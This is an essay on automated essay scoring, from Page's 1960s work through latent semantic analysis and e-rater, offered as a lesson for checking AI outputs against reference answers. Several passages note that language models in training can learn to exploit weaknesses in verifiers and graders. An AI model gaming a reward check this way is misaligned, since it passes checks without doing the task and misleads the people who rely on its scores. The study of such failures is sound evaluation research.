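# What automated essay scoring teaches about checking AI outputs against reference answers

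## Reference answers, proxies and validity

Automated essay scoring uses a computer to score essays, usually with a statistical model fitted to scores from human raters. It began as a research project in the 1960s and spread in the 1990s, when systems such as e-rater and the Intelligent Essay Assessor appeared. Developers of language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, now face a similar marking problem on a much larger scale. Their models produce more answers than people can read, so a program compares each answer with one that someone has already judged good, such as an entry in an answer key or a professional translation.

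That stored answer is the reference answer. A reference-matching check is any procedure that scores or accepts an output by how closely it agrees with one or more reference answers. It can pass a wrong or worthless answer, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. Essay scoring has a long record of both errors, much of it from exams whose takers stood to gain from a higher score. Much of that record, though, concerns features such as length and vocabulary, and it applies to reference answers only to the extent that a given system compared essays with references.

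### Four ways to compare an answer with a reference

The simplest and most common check is exact match, which passes an answer if it is the same string of characters as the reference, often after the program standardizes spacing and capitalization. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to test language models, and found exact matching in 81.3% of them. It works well for an answer like the name of a city, but badly for answers that can be written correctly in more than one way. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the example of "1/2" and "0.5".

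Word overlap is more forgiving because it gives credit for each word or phrase that the answer shares with the reference. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) gives the usual formulas. Token F1 combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared runs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

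A third kind of check compares embeddings. A trained model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The program then computes the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and is 1 when the directions are the same. Two texts can score well even if they have few words in common. The last kind of check gives a language model the question, the reference and the new answer, and asks it whether the new answer agrees with the reference.

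Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the reference answer is "Ice floats because it is less dense than water." The table shows how four possible answers score on word overlap with this reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Answer | Correct? | Its words found in the reference | Its adjacent word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats because it is more dense than water. | No | 8 of 9 (0.89) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
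| Water is less dense than ice because it floats. | No | 9 of 9 (1.00) | 4 of 8 (0.50) |
| Ice is less dense than water, so it floats. | Yes | 8 of 9 (0.89) | 4 of 8 (0.50) |
| Freezing spreads the molecules apart, so a given volume weighs less. | Yes | 1 of 11 (0.09) | 0 of 10 (0.00) |

Exact match rejects all four answers, including the two correct ones. Word overlap gives 0.89 to both the third answer, which is a correct rewording, and the first, which is false. It gives almost nothing to the fourth, which is correct. Changing the pass mark doesn't help, because any mark low enough to accept the fourth answer also accepts both false ones. Counting word pairs, as BLEU does, catches some of the scrambling in the second answer, but it scores the first answer, which has one wrong word, well above the correct rewording.

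The example is contrived, but the pattern is not unique to it. A writer can reverse a statement by changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully can mean replacing nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on short instructions by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words found in either. Reversed instructions scored about 0.72 against the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06. On the same measure, the first ice answer scores 0.80 and the fourth 0.05. Frias's collections were small and came from a single project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

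Embeddings should do better, and sometimes they do. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding kept a similarity of 0.96 after a harmless change from "may be" to "may very well be", but 0.98 after a negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) offers the explanation that the usual notion of similarity rests mainly on topic, which "The horse is white" shares with "The horse is not white". But when Frias built pairs in which reversals and rewordings shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups rated the rewording more similar to the original than the reversal in roughly 79% to 90% of comparisons. Some embeddings therefore capture the distinction between rewording and reversal, but in ordinary writing differences in wording tend to outweigh it.

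A check's performance can also depend on its pass mark. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared several checks with human judgement on trivia questions. For one model's answers, exact match and BLEU with a pass mark of 0.6 both did badly. ROUGE-L was middling with a pass mark of 0.3, but at 0.1 it joined the two language-model judges in the top group. So a crude overlap measure can work on short factual answers, but finding the right pass mark takes human judgements to compare against. Of the 61 papers in their survey that relied on an automated judge, only 14 had checked it against people.

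### Measuring, rewarding and blocking

Developers put reference-matching checks to three uses, and an error costs something different in each.

The first is measurement, in which a researcher runs a model on a set of questions and reports the percentage of answers that match the key. One mistaken verdict hardly matters, but if mistakes affect some models more than others, the ranking reflects the check as well as the models.

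The second use is as a reward in training. Gupta and Joshi survey reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to one question and a verifier (a program or second model that decides whether an output is correct) compares each with the reference. A match earns 1 and a failure 0, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of bad answer and the model sometimes produces it, training will tend to make it more common.

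Third, a check can serve as a gate that accepts or blocks single outputs while a system is running, so its errors are not averaged out over many outputs. Frias lists several gates that ship with ready-made cut-offs. One component of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, treats an answer as correct if its embedding similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Others are used to decide whether to reuse a stored answer or discard a document as a duplicate. Frias tested a gate meant to stop rewritten instructions from straying from the original. In this test it blocked nothing, letting through all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that broke the meaning. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and it passed because its similarity to the original was 0.96 and the gate blocked only rewrites below 0.60.

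The same software often does more than one of these jobs. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to tools the company is phasing out, describes string checks, overlap metrics and model graders for both evaluating and training models. The guide recommends comparing a model grader's scores with those of human experts, and warns that models in training sometimes learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. A check that is reliable for evaluation may therefore be unreliable as a training reward.

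### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, a former English teacher at the University of Connecticut, made the first serious attempt to score essays by computer. He started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published its first results in 1966. Page acknowledged that the computer could not observe what a teacher cares about, and he coined two words to distinguish that from what it could measure. A "trin" was an intrinsic quality of the essay, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" was something the computer could count that tended to go along with it, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Les Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) replaces these with the more familiar terms construct and proxy. The construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, and a proxy is a measurable feature that tends to accompany it.

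Ellis Page describes the procedure in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. The researchers then came up with features that might correlate with the teachers' judgements, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards so that a computer could count 30 of these features. Finally, the researchers used regression, a statistical method, to weight the counts so that together they predicted the teachers' scores.

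The weighted counts correlated with the human scores at 0.71, where 1 is perfect prediction. Average word length alone correlated at 0.51, the number of words in the essay at 0.32, and the number of common words at −0.48. The researchers also fitted weights on 138 essays and tested them on 138 essays by other students. The computer and four human judges agreed with one another about equally well, with correlations between any two of the five ranging from 0.44 to 0.61. Page concluded that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell which of the five was the machine.

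The program computed this score without comparing the essay to a reference essay or to any other essay, and the human scores affected it only through the weights. Page's plan for a "hypothetical complete essay grader" did include a reference-matching step, which would break the student's essay and a "key or master essay" into elementary propositions and count the agreements, allowing for synonyms. Page intended this step for subjects with settled content. It depended on linguistic software that did not yet exist, so in the 1960s the project could build only the scorer based on proxies.

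A proxy can predict scores very well and still be a poor thing to reward. Perelman, a persistent critic of automated scoring, compares it to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read, though anyone can buy books by the yard. The link between proxy and construct also varies with circumstances. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines data from several sources and finds that essay length accounted for about 40 to 60% of the differences in score when students had 25 minutes to write, around 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had three days.

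Agreement with human raters is not enough to show that a scoring system is valid. Attali and Burstein (2006), who developed such a system themselves, observe in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would plainly not be valid.

### What makes a score invalid

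In educational testing, "valid" has a more exact sense than "accurate". Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself, and that both the interpretation and the use need evidence. Michael Kane calls the case for an interpretation and use a validity argument. The overlap scores in the ice table might be valid evidence that a pupil has memorised a sentence without being valid evidence that the pupil understands why ice floats.

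Messick named two ways a score can fail to support its interpretation. One is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. This can make a test too easy for some people or too hard for others. Both happen with the ice answers, where the construct is understanding of why ice floats. The pupil who wrongly writes "more dense" scores well because the rest of the sentence copies the reference, while the pupil who writes about molecules scores badly for using different words.

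Language models run into the same irrelevant difficulty. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end every response with a set phrase so that a program could find the answer and compare it with the key. On free-form mathematics questions, this procedure understated the accuracy of one model, Llama-3 70B, by 30.4 percentage points. Almost all of the loss, 29.0 points, arose because the program could not find the answer in the response, so a score meant to measure mathematics largely measured whether the model followed the format.

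The other threat is construct underrepresentation, where the score leaves out something important about the construct. Counting words ignores their order, so "Water is less dense than ice because it floats" scores a perfect 1.00. Counting also gives "less" the same weight as "it", although the explanation depends on "less". Page's program largely ignored word order too.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test, and Messick warned that people will disagree about it. If a physics teacher wants pupils to use the concept of density by name, the answer about molecules should lose a mark, but not nine-tenths of the marks. The same applies to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct, something that nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. Researchers can't tell whether a model deserved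 to lose a mark unless they have said which capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Three questions, and two kinds of reference

Three questions apply to every reference-matching check, and all of them are older than language models.

The check may reward surface resemblance. In 1995, Page and a colleague, Nancy Petersen, called this the construct objection, meaning that the computer may not measure what matters in an essay.

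An automated scorer may reject correct answers that are unlike its references. Critics raised this objection with Page early on, asking, "What about the fellow who is really different?" The reply was an experiment in which 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxies predicted the ratings for creativity about as well as those for ideas or style. This is evidence in the computer's favour, but only about averages. A scorer can do well across 256 essays and still badly misjudge the one that is truly odd.

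A check invites gaming if someone can raise the score by exploiting how the check computes it, without doing better work. Page and Petersen called this the defensive objection, that computer scoring works only on essays written in good faith. The correlation of 0.71 doesn't address this objection, because the researchers picked their proxies after the pupils had written the essays, so no pupil could have written to suit them. When a language model is in training, gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever the check rewards.

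The value of comparing an answer with a reference depends a good deal on whether the reference is a sample of good work or the only right answer. Five top-scoring essays on a topic are a small sample of the possible good ones, so an essay that resembles none of them may still be excellent. But if a sum comes to 42, an answer of 41 is wrong however clearly the student sets out the working, and the check only has to recognise 42 in whatever form it appears.

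Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give some idea of the difference by comparing rule-based matching with the verdicts of a language model that had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the two agreed in 94.4% of cases. On CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage in their own words, they agreed in only 67.0%. Agreement can also be low when problems have one right answer, and it was 73.3% on the harder problems of a set called MATH. The answer key can also leave unclear whether two notations match. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π may depend on what the question asked for.

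Lessons from essay scoring should therefore apply most directly to translations, summaries and explanations, where the reference is one of many good answers. With a numerical key, the concern about penalising originality reduces to whether the check recognises equivalent forms of the answer. Gaming can be a problem with either kind of reference, since it depends on whether something other than the right answer can pass the check. The ice question falls between the two kinds because it has one correct explanation, but pupils can word it in many ways besides the reference sentence.

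## Scoring essays by their resemblance to graded essays

Page's plan to compare each essay with a "key or master essay" needed software that did not exist in the 1960s. By the end of the 1990s, two commercial systems were making roughly this kind of comparison. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, made by Knowledge Analysis Technologies, judged an essay's content by its similarity to other texts. E-rater, which the test publisher Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999, compared an essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays and also measured many other features. How useful either system is as a precedent depends on what it compared the essay with and how much of the score came from that comparison.

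### Latent semantic analysis

The Intelligent Essay Assessor uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates how close two texts are in meaning. It produces an early kind of embedding. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) explains the method with a small example.

The program starts from background reading, such as the textbook for a course, and builds a large table from it. Each row stands for a word, each column stands for a passage, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The program adjusts these counts so that the more informative words weigh more. It then applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table X as a product of three others:

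X = W × S × C′

W describes the words and C the passages, both in terms of a new set of dimensions. S holds one number per dimension, which measures how much that dimension contributes to the table. The program keeps only the dimensions with the largest numbers, usually a hundred or more. Each word then has a vector with one coordinate per remaining dimension.

Dropping dimensions moves words closer together if they occur alongside similar words. The example uses the titles of nine technical memos, five on how people use computers and four on a branch of mathematics called graph theory. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, and the correlation between their rows in the original table is −0.38. But both occur alongside "computer", "interface" and "system", and when the program keeps only two dimensions, the correlation rises to 0.94. The correlation between "human" and "minors",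 a term from graph theory, falls from −0.29 to −0.83. The method can therefore detect that two texts are about the same thing even if they share few words, which plain word overlap cannot do.

The vector for a whole text is the average of its words' vectors, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine between their averages. Rearranging the words therefore doesn't change a text's vector. The developers acknowledged this in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* (Landauer, Laham and colleagues, 1997), which gives two sentences with the same vector. One is about an office worker with a drinking problem, and the other is about a manager who has been drinking and hits a sales worker with a bottle.

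### Turning similarity into a grade

The patent on the method, Foltz, Landauer and colleagues' *Methods for analysis and evaluation of the semantic content of a writing*, describes several ways to turn a cosine into a grade. One finds the expert-graded essays most similar to the new essay and averages their grades, giving more weight to the more similar essays. If the three most similar essays have grades of 4, 4 and 3 and cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the new essay gets (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ 2.4, or about 3.7.

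Another version compares the new essay with a "standard reference text" instead of graded essays. This text may be a textbook section or the professor's model answer, and the grade depends only on its cosine similarity to the essay. This is reference matching in the strict sense. The version that uses graded essays also compares the new essay with bad ones, and gives it a bad grade if it closely resembles them.

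Averaging the grades of graded essays, weighted by similarity, does not penalize an essay for being unusual. If an essay is only half as similar to every graded essay as a typical one would be, all the weights halve and the grade stays the same, although it now comes from essays that are not much like the one being scored. When essays are compared with a single standard text, low similarity directly means a low grade, so a novel correct answer is much more likely to be wrongly rejected. A scoring program can at least detect unusual essays. *Improving performance of automated scoring* (2013) points out that an essay's measured features indicate how well it fits within the range of the training essays.

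Landauer, Laham and colleagues tried both versions on 94 undergraduate essays of about 250 words each on the anatomy, function and purpose of the heart. Two professional readers from ETS graded every essay from 1 to 5 for how much the student knew and had correctly conveyed. The students also took a 40-point short-answer test on the same topic, which measured their knowledge independently of the essays.

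| Source of the grade | Correlation with the readers' average grade | Correlation with the short-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most similar graded essays | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| One section of a biology textbook | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| The human readers | 0.77 (with each other) | 0.70 |

This is good evidence that reference matching can work. With one textbook section as its only standard, the program predicted the students' test results slightly better than the professional readers did. The program was not simply rewarding long essays, since word count had almost no correlation with the readers' grades (0.03).

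Resemblance was only part of the score in both versions. The other part was the length of the essay's vector, which the researchers interpret as the amount of relevant information in the essay. Taken separately, the cosine with the textbook section correlated with the readers' grades at 0.63, and vector length at 0.65. The study was small, and several of the patent's inventors ran it. When they applied the graded-essay version to 273 psychology essays, the program agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65), but the results varied by topic. On aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, the graders agreed with each other at 0.75, and the program agreed with them at 0.60.

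### McGee's altered essays

Knowledge Analysis Technologies advertised its Intelligent Essay Assessor as a product that "measures factual knowledge" and in which meaning is dominant. In 2001 Tim McGee, who ran a college writing programme, set out to learn what the company meant by "meaning". The company's public demonstration page offered sample essays on several topics, including the heart and aphasia. McGee recounts in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor* that he took the best-scoring samples on two topics and one sample on a third, altered them, and submitted them again.

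| Essay | What McGee changed | Overall score | Content | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart | Put its 13 sentences in reverse order | 4, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 3 |
| The Great Depression | Reversed its factual claims throughout | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 4, then 4 |
| Types of aphasia | Turned it into nonsense with much the same vocabulary | 7, then 7 | 7, then 6 | 6, then 7 |

In the history essay, McGee changed Roosevelt from a moderate to a radical and moved the stock market crash from 1929 to 1938. The new aphasia essay proposed attaching the patient's angular gyrus to his occipital lobe. It lost one point out of ten for content but gained one for mechanics, so its overall score did not change. McGee repeated the tests four years later and got the same scores.

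The content score of the heart essay could not have changed, because reordering sentences does not affect the average of their words. The patent also includes a measure of coherence, the cosine between each sentence and the next, but this would not have detected the change either, because reversing the order of the sentences leaves each one with the same neighbours. A random shuffle would have been easier for the program to detect, because it would have changed which sentences were adjacent.

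We learn more from the history essay, because McGee changed the words themselves. Opposites such as "expand" and "diminish" tend to occur in similar contexts, and latent semantic analysis gives words from similar contexts similar vectors. The program may also have ignored "not"; in the heart study, the researchers removed 439 common words before the analysis. Miller's *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis* gives a more realistic example of the same weakness. A human grader would take marks off a student who consistently confuses the left and right ventricles, but the method would not detect the mistake.

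McGee's evidence is limited to three essays that no student would have written in good faith. The program reported only whole numbers, which could hide small changes. No human rater scored the altered versions, though it is hard to imagine one giving the backwards history of the Depression full marks for content. McGee also does not say whether the demonstration compared essays with graded essays or with a standard text.

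Landauer, Laham and colleagues had already answered objections of this kind. They argued that such examples prove only that a method that ignores word order will sometimes be wrong, and reveal almost nothing about how often. Someone who writes at length about the heart and chooses the right mix of general and technical words will usually have put them together correctly. The heart study supports this for students who were trying to show what they knew. McGee deliberately broke the link between vocabulary and knowledge, and the program could not detect it. The correlation of 0.77 and the false acceptances are therefore compatible, because the same method was applied to different kinds of writers. According to the 1998 introduction, the method performs best on averages over many cases and often goes wrong on individual sentences.

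Miller describes components of the Intelligent Essay Assessor that flag essays that are nonsensical, copied or full of buzzwords. The demonstration still gave McGee's nonsense 7 out of 10.

There is some evidence that seeing a score of this kind changes how students write. Miller describes State the Essence, a program that taught elementary school pupils to write summaries. It used latent semantic analysis to compare a pupil's summary with each section of the original text, gave a numerical score for coverage, and let the pupil revise and resubmit as often as they liked. Many pupils became preoccupied with the number and tried to raise it "by the cheapest means possible", neglecting good writing. Human graders then penalised them heavily for organisation and mechanics. The developers replaced the number with a set of bars and found some improvement in how pupils used the program.

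The pupils gamed a real reference-matching check even though there was no exam or anything else serious at stake. A visible score and unlimited attempts were enough. The pupils did not need to understand the mathematics, because they could see which changes affected the score.

### The ten features of e-rater V.2

E-rater works quite differently. Version 2, which Attali and Burstein introduced in 2006, computes ten features of an essay and takes a weighted average.

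- **Errors and style:** four features, which are the rates of problems in grammar, usage, mechanics and style.
- **Structure:** organization, which compares the essay with a basic five-paragraph plan, and development, which is the average length of the essay's structural parts, such as its main points.
- **Words:** vocabulary level, which reflects how common the essay's words are in general use, and average word length.
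- **Resemblance to graded essays:** two features that compare the essay's words with those in graded essays on the same topic.

The organization score also comes from comparing the essay with a model, in this case an outline that doesn't specify content. The outline has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. An essay loses credit for any missing part and gains none for a fourth main point.

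For the resemblance features, e-rater needs a sample of essays that people have already scored from 1 to 6. It pools the essays at each score level and gives every word a weight for that level:

W(i,s) = F(i,s) ÷ MaxF(s) × log(N ÷ N(i))

F(i,s) is the number of times word i occurs in the essays at score level s, and MaxF(s) is the count for the most frequent word at that level. N is the number of essays in the whole sample, and N(i) is the number that contain word i. The first part of the formula is large for words that occur often at that score level. The second is large for words that few essays use, and zero for a word that every essay uses, since log 1 is 0. E-rater weights the words of a new essay in the same way, using the essay's own counts in the first part.

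Suppose only three words matter, "wages", "drive" and "prices", and the sample has 1,000 essays. "Wages" and "prices" each occur in 100 essays and "drive" in 10, so with base-10 logarithms the second part of the formula is 1 for "wages" and "prices" and 2 for "drive". In the essays that scored 6, "wages" occurs 40 times, "prices" 20 times and "drive" 10 times. Two very short new essays make opposite claims.

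| Word | Weight at score level 6 | Weight in "Wages drive prices" | Weight in "Prices drive wages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wages | 40 ÷ 40 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drive | 10 ÷ 40 × 2 = 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| prices | 20 ÷ 40 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

To get the cosine, the program multiplies the weights word by word, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the first essay this gives (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ (√6 × √1.5), which is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83. The second essay has the same weights, so its cosine is also 0.83.

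E-rater computes six of these cosines, one for each score level, and derives two features from them. The first is the score level with the highest cosine, which sorts the essay into the group it most resembles. The second is the cosine with the top level, usually 6. If an essay's cosines with levels 1 to 6 are 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.50, the first feature is 4 and the second is 0.50. Only the second is strictly a reference-matching check, because it measures closeness to work that people judged good.

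Unlike latent semantic analysis, these cosines don't account for synonyms. Miller imagines a class writing about German shepherds in which one student calls the dogs Alsatians throughout. If no essay in the sample uses that word, the student loses credit even though the name is correct.

### Do good essays use the same words?

The two features assume that essays of similar quality use similar words. Attali and Burstein's data, from more than 25,000 essays on 64 topics, support this only modestly. Among pupils in grades 6 to 11, the score level with the highest cosine correlated with a human rater's score at between 0.2 and 0.4, well below the 0.77 that the graded-essay version of latent semantic analysis reached on the heart essays.

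The two resemblance features were also unstable across topics. Almost 2,000 pupils had written two essays on different topics, so Attali and Burstein could check whether pupils who did well on a feature in one essay also did well on it in the other. The correlation was in the mid 0.40s for most features but very low for the resemblance features. Some of this instability may be legitimate, since a pupil can know more about one topic than another, but it is still a problem for a test that is supposed to measure general writing ability.

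The weight that best predicted human scores also varied widely from test to test. The best weight for cosine similarity to the top-scoring essays was 13% for opinion essays on the GMAT, a business school admissions test, and rounded to zero for essays by pupils in grades 7, 11 and 12.

The heart essays fit the assumption much better. Without using grades or a textbook, Landauer, Laham and colleagues arranged all 94 essays along a single line so that their positions reproduced the similarities between them as closely as possible. An essay's position on the line still correlated with the readers' grades at 0.59 and with the short-answer test at 0.66. The researchers' explanation is that the question made essays differ mainly in how much correct information they contained.

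An opinion question doesn't call for a particular body of facts. One of Attali and Burstein's sample topics is whether the school year should be longer and vacations shorter. One excellent essay might discuss the cost of childcare and another the history of farming, and they would share little vocabulary beyond the words of the question. So the assumption that good essays use similar words seems sound when a question calls for particular facts, but weak when good answers can go in different directions.

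### How much resemblance added

In the 2006 models, the two resemblance features accounted for about 15% of the total weight on average. They accounted for less than 30% even on the GMAT's argument task, which asks for a critique of a flawed argument and should depend more on content. Attali and Burstein also built models without the two features, and the resulting scores agreed with human scores about as well as the full models' scores did.

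*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) examined the question on a much larger scale. It used essays from the argument and issue tasks of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and from one task of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The argument task asks for a critique of a given argument, while the other two ask for the writer's own opinion. There were 139 argument topics, 113 issue topics and 26 TOEFL topics, most with thousands of essays.

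The researchers scored the essays with three models. A generic model used the eight features that ignore content and learned its weights from essays on other topics. A second model used the same eight features but learned from essays on the topic in question. A third added the resemblance features. On each of the three tasks, the first two models had the same correlation with human scores, so training on the particular topic did not improve the correlation. The table compares the second and third models.

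| Task | Weight of the resemblance features | Correlation with a human rater without them | Correlation with them | Correlation between two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | 20% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GRE issue | 11% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| TOEFL | 6% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Resemblance to graded essays may add little information once a program has measured an essay's form. Organization and development alone carried 58% to 60% of the weight in these models, and the gain on the opinion tasks was only 0.01. The gain was larger on the argument task, where the given argument has particular flaws and good essays are more likely to mention the same ones. That fits the contrast between the heart essays and opinion essays.

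Attali and colleagues conclude instead that content is not important in how people score these essays. If human raters mostly reward structure and fluency, even a good measure of content would add little to a program that predicts their scores. The researchers acknowledge that many raters would find this surprising. In one study they cite, raters asked to weight different qualities by importance gave about 30% of the weight to the treatment of the topic. In another, raters who thought aloud as they scored commented mostly on content and organisation. Attali and colleagues reply that raters' beliefs about their own scoring need not match the scores they give.

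That reply is fair, but their conclusion assumes that the two features measure content well, and the features only compare vocabulary. A rater who cares whether an argument holds together is responding to content that the cosines don't measure, since "Wages drive prices" and "Prices drive wages" contain the same words. The features also overlap with the rest of the model. When Attali and colleagues left them out, the weight of these features spread across the other eight, as one would expect if good content and good form often occur together. A small gain therefore shows that resemblance added little new information about the human scores, but not whether the raters ignored content or the program failed to measure it.

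In the heart study, readers judged how much the students knew, and the cosine between each essay and a single textbook section correlated with the readers' grades at 0.63. Resemblance can therefore be informative, but how much a comparison with references can contribute depends heavily on what the human scores are meant to reward.

### How close each system comes to reference matching

The Intelligent Essay Assessor is a true precedent for embedding checks on AI outputs when it grades against a standard text, because both make the same kind of comparison. Modern embeddings take account of word order, so McGee's reversed sentences are not a fair guide to them. His reversed facts are more relevant, because current embeddings can still give a negated sentence a high similarity score. When the standard is a set of graded essays, the system is a looser precedent, because it can recognise typical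 bad work as well as good, which a check against only correct answers cannot do. In either case, the result included scores for style and mechanics as well as content, though Attali and Burstein report that the system's developers considered content the most important part.

E-rater is a weak precedent for checking AI outputs against reference answers, because only two of its features measured resemblance to graded essays. Together they carried about a seventh of the weight in the 2006 models, and only one of them measured closeness to good essays. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, describe a later version with eleven features, two of them for content, and say that it still "emphasizes form over content". When e-rater gives a bad essay a high score, the most likely explanation is that the essay did well on structure, length or vocabulary.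 Its resemblance to good essays may have had little to do with the score.

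## Attempts to fool e-rater, by writers and by a nonsense generator

Most of e-rater's score comes from an essay's form, so a writer who produces the form without the substance should be able to get a high score. ETS tested this in 2001 by inviting people to trick the program. In 2014 Les Perelman and three students built a generator of nonsense essays, and ETS later built a detector in response.

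### The 2001 challenge

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked people who knew about writing or language to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Burstein had helped develop e-rater, so ETS was looking for faults in its own product.

Wendler and Bridgeman include the team's summary of the study in their collection of GRE research. The participants were undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors, test specialists from ETS and the coordinator of a university language centre. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They gave each participant two GRE questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. Participants were also asked to explain why the trick should work. Twenty-seven people sent in 63 essays, compared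 with the 108 they would have produced if everyone had written all four.

Two trained readers scored every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for essays that ignored the question. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any particular writer was attempting. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the readers' average score.

| Writer's prediction | Essays | E-rater's score differed in the predicted direction | It differed by a point or more |
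|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater will score it too high | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 (67%) |
| E-rater will score it too low | 24 | 10 (42%) | 6 (25%) |

The other nine essays came without a prediction. The last column is more informative, because a gap of half a point means little. If one reader gives an essay 4 and the other gives it 5, their average is 4.5, so e-rater will be half a point off even if it matches either reader's score. But e-rater overrated three of the essays by three points or more.

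The crudest tactics produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers'. Some writers repeated a set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded the first sentence, changed a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, some essays with repeated paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. So did some that borrowed key phrases from the question but agreed with the passage they were supposed to analyse. Essays that rambled or argued badly also did well with e-rater, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences.

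Repetition probably didn't raise scores through e-rater's comparison with graded essays. In e-rater V.2, an essay pasted in three times has exactly the same cosines as the original, because every word count triples. If the 2001 version compared vocabulary in a similar way, repetition must have raised scores through other features, most likely those that reward length. A vocabulary comparison does reward relevant words, so some of the score inflation may have come from resemblance to good essays, but it is unclear how much.

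The readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82, while e-rater's correlated with theirs at 0.42 and 0.37. In a companion study, the same team had collected essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to trick anyone. E-rater came within a point of the human raters on 93% of those essays, and the raters came within a point of each other on 99%. In the challenge study, the figures were 65% and 92%. Trickery therefore lowered agreement between the human readers by seven percentage points and agreement between e-rater and the readers by 28. Knowing what the study was about may have helped the readers, since they could be on their guard.

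A sample like this can't show how often test-takers fool e-rater, and 0.4 is not an estimate of e-rater's accuracy in an exam. The writers were few, most knew far more about language than a typical candidate, and they had read a description of the software. They may also have sent in only the essays they had most faith in. But the study's handful of examples is enough to show that some bad essays could get top marks. Powers and colleagues were right to conclude only that e-rater might fail if a high-stakes test used it as the sole scorer.

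### Why low scores were harder to get

If e-rater had a strong bias against unusual writing, people who knew how it worked should also have been able to write essays that it scored below the readers' average. Only 10 of their 24 predictions were correct, which is not clearly better than guessing, since e-rater's score will often fall below that average by chance.

But getting an essay underrated was harder than getting one overrated, which partly explains why so few attempts at it succeeded. To get an essay overrated, a writer only has to write badly and add the things e-rater counts. An underrated essay has to impress two human readers while lacking the features that raise e-rater's score, and good essays usually have those features. If a writer deliberately removes them, the readers may dislike the essay too, in which case both scores fall and the prediction fails.

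NCTE reports that the essays e-rater did underrate had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. It makes sense that subtle transitions lowered scores, because e-rater looked for cue words, and a writer who moves smoothly from one idea to the next needs few of them. Allusions may have lowered scores because they bring in names and words that graded essays on the topic don't contain, though this is a guess.

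This is weak evidence that e-rater penalised originality. It rests on ten essays, and e-rater scored four of them only half a point too low and none more than two points too low. It is equally weak evidence that e-rater did not penalise originality, because the researchers asked for essays that would score too low rather than for original ones.

### The BABEL generator

In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman recalls often hearing automated scoring defended on the grounds that only experts can use these tricks successfully. He decided to test that claim by fooling the scorers with another computer, which is less intelligent than any student.

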